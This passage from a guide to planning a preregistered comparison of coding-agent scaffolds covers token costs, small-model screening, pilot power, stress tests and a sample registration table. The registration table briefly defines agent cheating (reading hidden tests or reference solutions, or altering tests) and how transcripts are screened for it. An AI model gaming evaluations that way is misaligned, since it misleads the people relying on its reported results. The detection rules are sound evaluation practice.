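The small model can also cost more than expected. Haiku 5.5's prices rise fivefold for prompts over 100,000 tokens. In the *FlowPlan* study, Haiku 4.5's calls after its first edit averaged about 78,000 tokens, so some calls would probably exceed that threshold. If every call did, an episode would cost 26 cents and the screen $369. Hosted sandboxes could add to the cost. OpenAI charges 12 cents for 20 minutes in a 4-gigabyte container, more than twice the price of the small model's tokens per episode. That would add at least $389 for all 3,240 episodes, so the plan assumes the team uses its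 own machines.

Both companies offer some processing at half price. Anthropic's discount is for batches of requests that it answers later, which works poorly for agents because each turn depends on the reply to the previous one.

The reasoning setting can matter more than any of these. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, ran the model Kimi K3 2,700 times on five SWE-bench Verified tasks. The typical cost rose from $0.12 per run at low thinking effort to $0.56 at maximum. The same proportional increase would raise the cost of a $2 episode to about $9.30. The *FlowPlan* token counts come from runs at low effort, so the team should keep that setting or measure the cost again.

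### From seven arms to three

Grading the reference solution and an empty attempt on all 290 tasks takes about an hour and a half. The team also runs all seven scaffolds against a mock server.

The small-model screen then removes any change that crashes, submits empty patches or scores at least 10 points below the baseline. The two highest-scoring remaining changes go on to the pilot. The team should ignore the size of these changes' lead over the baseline, because even if all six changes did nothing, the best would lead by about 2.3 points on average with the small model's σ² of 0.064 from the section on cheap models, or by 2.8 points if σ² were 0.10.

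If one change adds 5 points on the small model and the others do nothing, that change will finish in the top two about 95% of the time. If it helps only the frontier model, its chance of doing so is one in three, the same as any other change.

The *FlowPlan* results show how such a screen could go wrong. *FlowPlan* tested seven scaffold changes with both Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5, running each once per task. Here are the results for four of the changes on SWE-bench Pro.

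| Scaffold | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43.0% | 52.5% |
| Agent may not run code | 48.1% | 50.6% |
| Separate search for the faulty code (SHERLOC) | 48.1% | 58.2% |
| Repair planned on a graph of the code's control flow (FlowPlan) | 46.8% | 56.3% |
| Advice from past repairs and earlier stopping (EET) | 46.2% | 63.3% |

A screen with Haiku 4.5 would have promoted SHERLOC and the ban on running code but dropped EET, which did best with Sonnet 5. Some of the difference in ranking between the two models is probably noise. EET's gain was the only significant one among 40 comparisons of success rates, so it may be partly luck.

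### What the pilot can measure

The pilot runs the baseline and the two promoted changes on the frontier model. With 80 episodes per arm, the difference between two success rates has a standard error of about 5 points, as large as the effect the team is looking for. If one change adds 5 points and the other does nothing, the better one will score higher 83% of the time. That is reliable enough for choosing between them, so the team advances the higher scorer. But a change with a true 5-point gain would fail to outscore the baseline in about one pilot in six, so the team doesn't drop both changes just because they trail the baseline.

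Cost is easier to measure. Smékal found that the costs of repeated runs of the same task typically differ from their average by a factor of 1.34. At that level of noise, the pilot can estimate the ratio of two arms' costs to within about 5%, leaving aside differences between tasks. The team drops a change that costs more than 1.5 times the baseline. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites a larger gap, a 2.5-fold range in cost per finished feature across scaffolds using the same model. The team should compare costs in dollars rather than tokens. The same paper cites a case in which removing 38% of the tokens returned by tools raised the bill by 7%, because the agent took extra turns to recover the lost information.

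Asking the agent to forecast its own costs is a poor substitute for this pilot. Bai and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's forecasts were unreliable and cost about a third as much as doing the tasks.

The team writes these rules before the pilot starts. Chen did this when testing whether a failure seen in one company's agent also occurred in another's. The second agent didn't fail that way in any of 120 pilot episodes, so Chen removed it under the registered rule. This halved the cost of the experiment but left open whether the finding held for other models.

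The plan has about a 65% chance (0.95 × 0.83 × 0.82 over the three stages) of finding a change that adds 5 points on both models. If the change helps only the frontier model, the chance is about 23%.

The team could instead use the small model only to find broken changes, and run all seven arms in the frontier pilot. That costs another $640 and gives a 46% chance whether or not the small model benefits. It is the better choice if the team thinks the small model has less than about a 55% chance of benefiting from the same change.

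### Reading the final result

With σ² at 0.10 and τ² at 0.01, the variance formula gives a standard error of 1.7 points for the final difference. The study can reach one of three conclusions.

| Measured lead over the baseline | Conclusion | Chance if the change does nothing | Chance if it adds 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 points or more | Adopt the change | 2.5% | 82% |
| 1.6 to 3.4 points | Undecided, so keep the baseline | 15% | 15% |
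| Below 1.6 points | Keep the baseline; a 5-point gain is unlikely | 82% | 2.5% |

A measured lead of 3.4 points is evidence that the change helps, but not that it helps by at least 5 points. To show that large a gain, the team would need a measured lead of about 8.4 points, which would put the whole 95% interval above 5. If the team adopted the change only when the measured lead was at least 5 points, it would reject a true 5-point gain half the time.

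The result also can't show that the chosen change is the best of the six. Four of the changes never ran on the frontier model, and the fifth had only 80 episodes there.

### Stress tests

| What differs from the plan | Total cost | Power to detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $3,750 | 82% |
| τ² is 0.02 | $3,750 | 76% |
| σ² is 0.16 | $3,750 | 65% |
| Checks remove 29 tasks, leaving 171 for the comparison | $3,286 | 76% |
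| A frontier episode costs $3 | $5,590 | 82% |
| A frontier episode costs $3, with 3 repeats | $4,390 | 72% |
| A fifth repeat | $4,550 | 89% |

The scores of Bjarnason and colleagues imply values of σ² from 0.02 to 0.16. The plan's 0.10 is close to the median of these values, so it is a reasonable assumption but not a cautious one.

The pilot checks the assumption that σ² is 0.10, under which about 24 of its 120 pairs of repeats should disagree. If 30 or more disagree, the team adds a fifth repeat for $800, which would raise power from 65% to 74% at a σ² of 0.16. The fifth repeat would also restore power to 82% if τ² were 0.02, or to 83% if only 171 tasks were left, but the pilot is too small to measure τ². A team with no other use for the reserve could plan five repeats from the start.

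If episodes cost $3, the full comparison no longer fits the budget. Keeping four repeats but running only 150 tasks would give 71% power. Running three repeats on all 200 tasks would cost the same and give similar power.

To avoid running out of money halfway through, the team runs the comparison in passes. In each pass, it runs both arms once on every task, which costs $800 at the planned price. It starts a new pass only if the remaining money covers the average cost of a pass plus 10%. If episodes cost more than about $3.30 each, the team can't count on a third pass and should postpone the study, because two passes would give only 57% power.

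The plan would probably miss smaller gains, since it has only about a 41% chance of detecting a true 3-point gain. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (2026) reports a similar calculation for 110 tasks with two repeats. That study had 91% power for its smallest effect of interest on both main outcomes, but only 29% for a 5-point effect. The researchers calculated the 29% figure before the run, so readers could tell that a null result would be weak evidence against small effects.

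### The registration

The team writes the registration after the pilot and before the first episode of the comparison. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) froze its protocol, had two independent services timestamp the hash, and disclosed that one of the 14 included runs had started before the freeze. The team should keep the start time of every episode so that it can disclose any similar exception.

Model names need similar care. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's default version as `gpt-6-astra`, with no date in the name, and lists five levels of reasoning effort. A registration that gave only that name wouldn't specify which level was used or show whether the model had changed.

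The plan should also include a spending limit for each episode. *FlowPlan* stopped SWE-bench episodes at $2, roughly four times the average cost with Haiku 4.5 at list prices. A $2 limit would cut off many ordinary episodes in this study, while keeping the same ratio to average cost gives a limit of $8.

Studies differ in how they treat infrastructure failures. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) counts an episode lost to a sandbox crash or a timeout at the model provider as a failure. That rule is simple, but if an arm normally passed half its tasks and an outage hit 3% of its episodes, its score would fall by 1.5 points. The sample plan therefore allows one rerun of each episode lost this way.

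Departing from the plan can mean paying to repeat the test. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) used a different agent and scoring method from those it had registered. It reported that run as exploratory and repeated the test as registered, with 20 cases per arm. The expected effect appeared under the registered scoring method but not when the agents were scored against known facts. Here a repeat would cost $3,200, far more than the reserve, so the team has to get the agent and the grader right the first time.

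The unit of analysis is the task. In an example with five tasks and three repeats, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) averages the repeats first, then compares five pairs of scores rather than fifteen. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a larger registered comparison of scaffolds, also fixed its hypotheses and exclusion rules in advance. It reports that it could detect a drop of about 5.8 points for one combination of model, scaffold and benchmark. The equivalent figure for this study is 4.9 points.

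Suppose the pilot confirms the $2 price, 24 of the 120 pairs disagree, and change D scores higher than its rival. The registration would then read as follows.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does change D raise the agent's success rate on new tasks of this kind? The smallest effect of interest is 5 percentage points. |
| Earlier work | Six changes screened on 50 tasks with Claude Haiku 5.5 (1,400 episodes). Two changes piloted on 40 other tasks with Claude Fable 5.2 (240 episodes). No model has run on the 200 tasks below. |
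| Arms | A: baseline scaffold. B: the same scaffold with change D. The attached file gives the code version and full prompts of each. |
| Model and limits | Claude Fable 5.2 through Anthropic's own service, low reasoning effort. At most $8 and 60 minutes per episode. |
| Tasks | The 200 identifiers in the attached list. No removals after the first episode, except for a fault found while scores are hidden and handled the same way in both arms. |
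| Repeats | Four passes. Each pass runs A and B back to back on every task, in random order. |
| Infrastructure failures | One rerun if the log shows a lost connection to the model or a sandbox that never started. A second such failure counts as a failed episode. Reaching a limit also counts as a failure. |
| Cheating | Reading the hidden tests or the reference solution, or altering the tests. A program searches every transcript, and a reviewer who doesn't know the arm confirms each case. Cheating counts as failure. The report also gives the results with these episodes discarded and with their original scores. |
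| Analysis | Average the repeats on each task, subtract A from B, and average the 200 differences. Calculate the standard error from the spread of those differences. Use a two-sided test at the 5% level, run by the attached script. |
| Expected power | 82% for a 5-point gain, if σ² is 0.10 and τ² is 0.01. |
| Decision | Adopt D if B leads by at least 1.96 standard errors. Otherwise keep A. If the 95% interval lies wholly below 5 points, report that a 5-point gain is unlikely. |
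| Looks at the data | None at the scores until the last pass ends. A program may report costs and infrastructure failures. |
| Spending | At most $4,450. Start a pass only if the remaining money covers the average cost of a pass plus 10%, using the pilot's cost for the first. With fewer than three complete passes, report the result as exploratory. |
| Changes to the plan | Date each one and give the reason. After the scores are open, also report the result under the original plan. If the provider retires the model before three passes are complete, stop and report the result as exploratory. |
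| Claims this run cannot support | That D is the best of the six changes, or that it would help another model. |
| Date | Timestamp of this page and its attachments from an outside service, before the first episode. |
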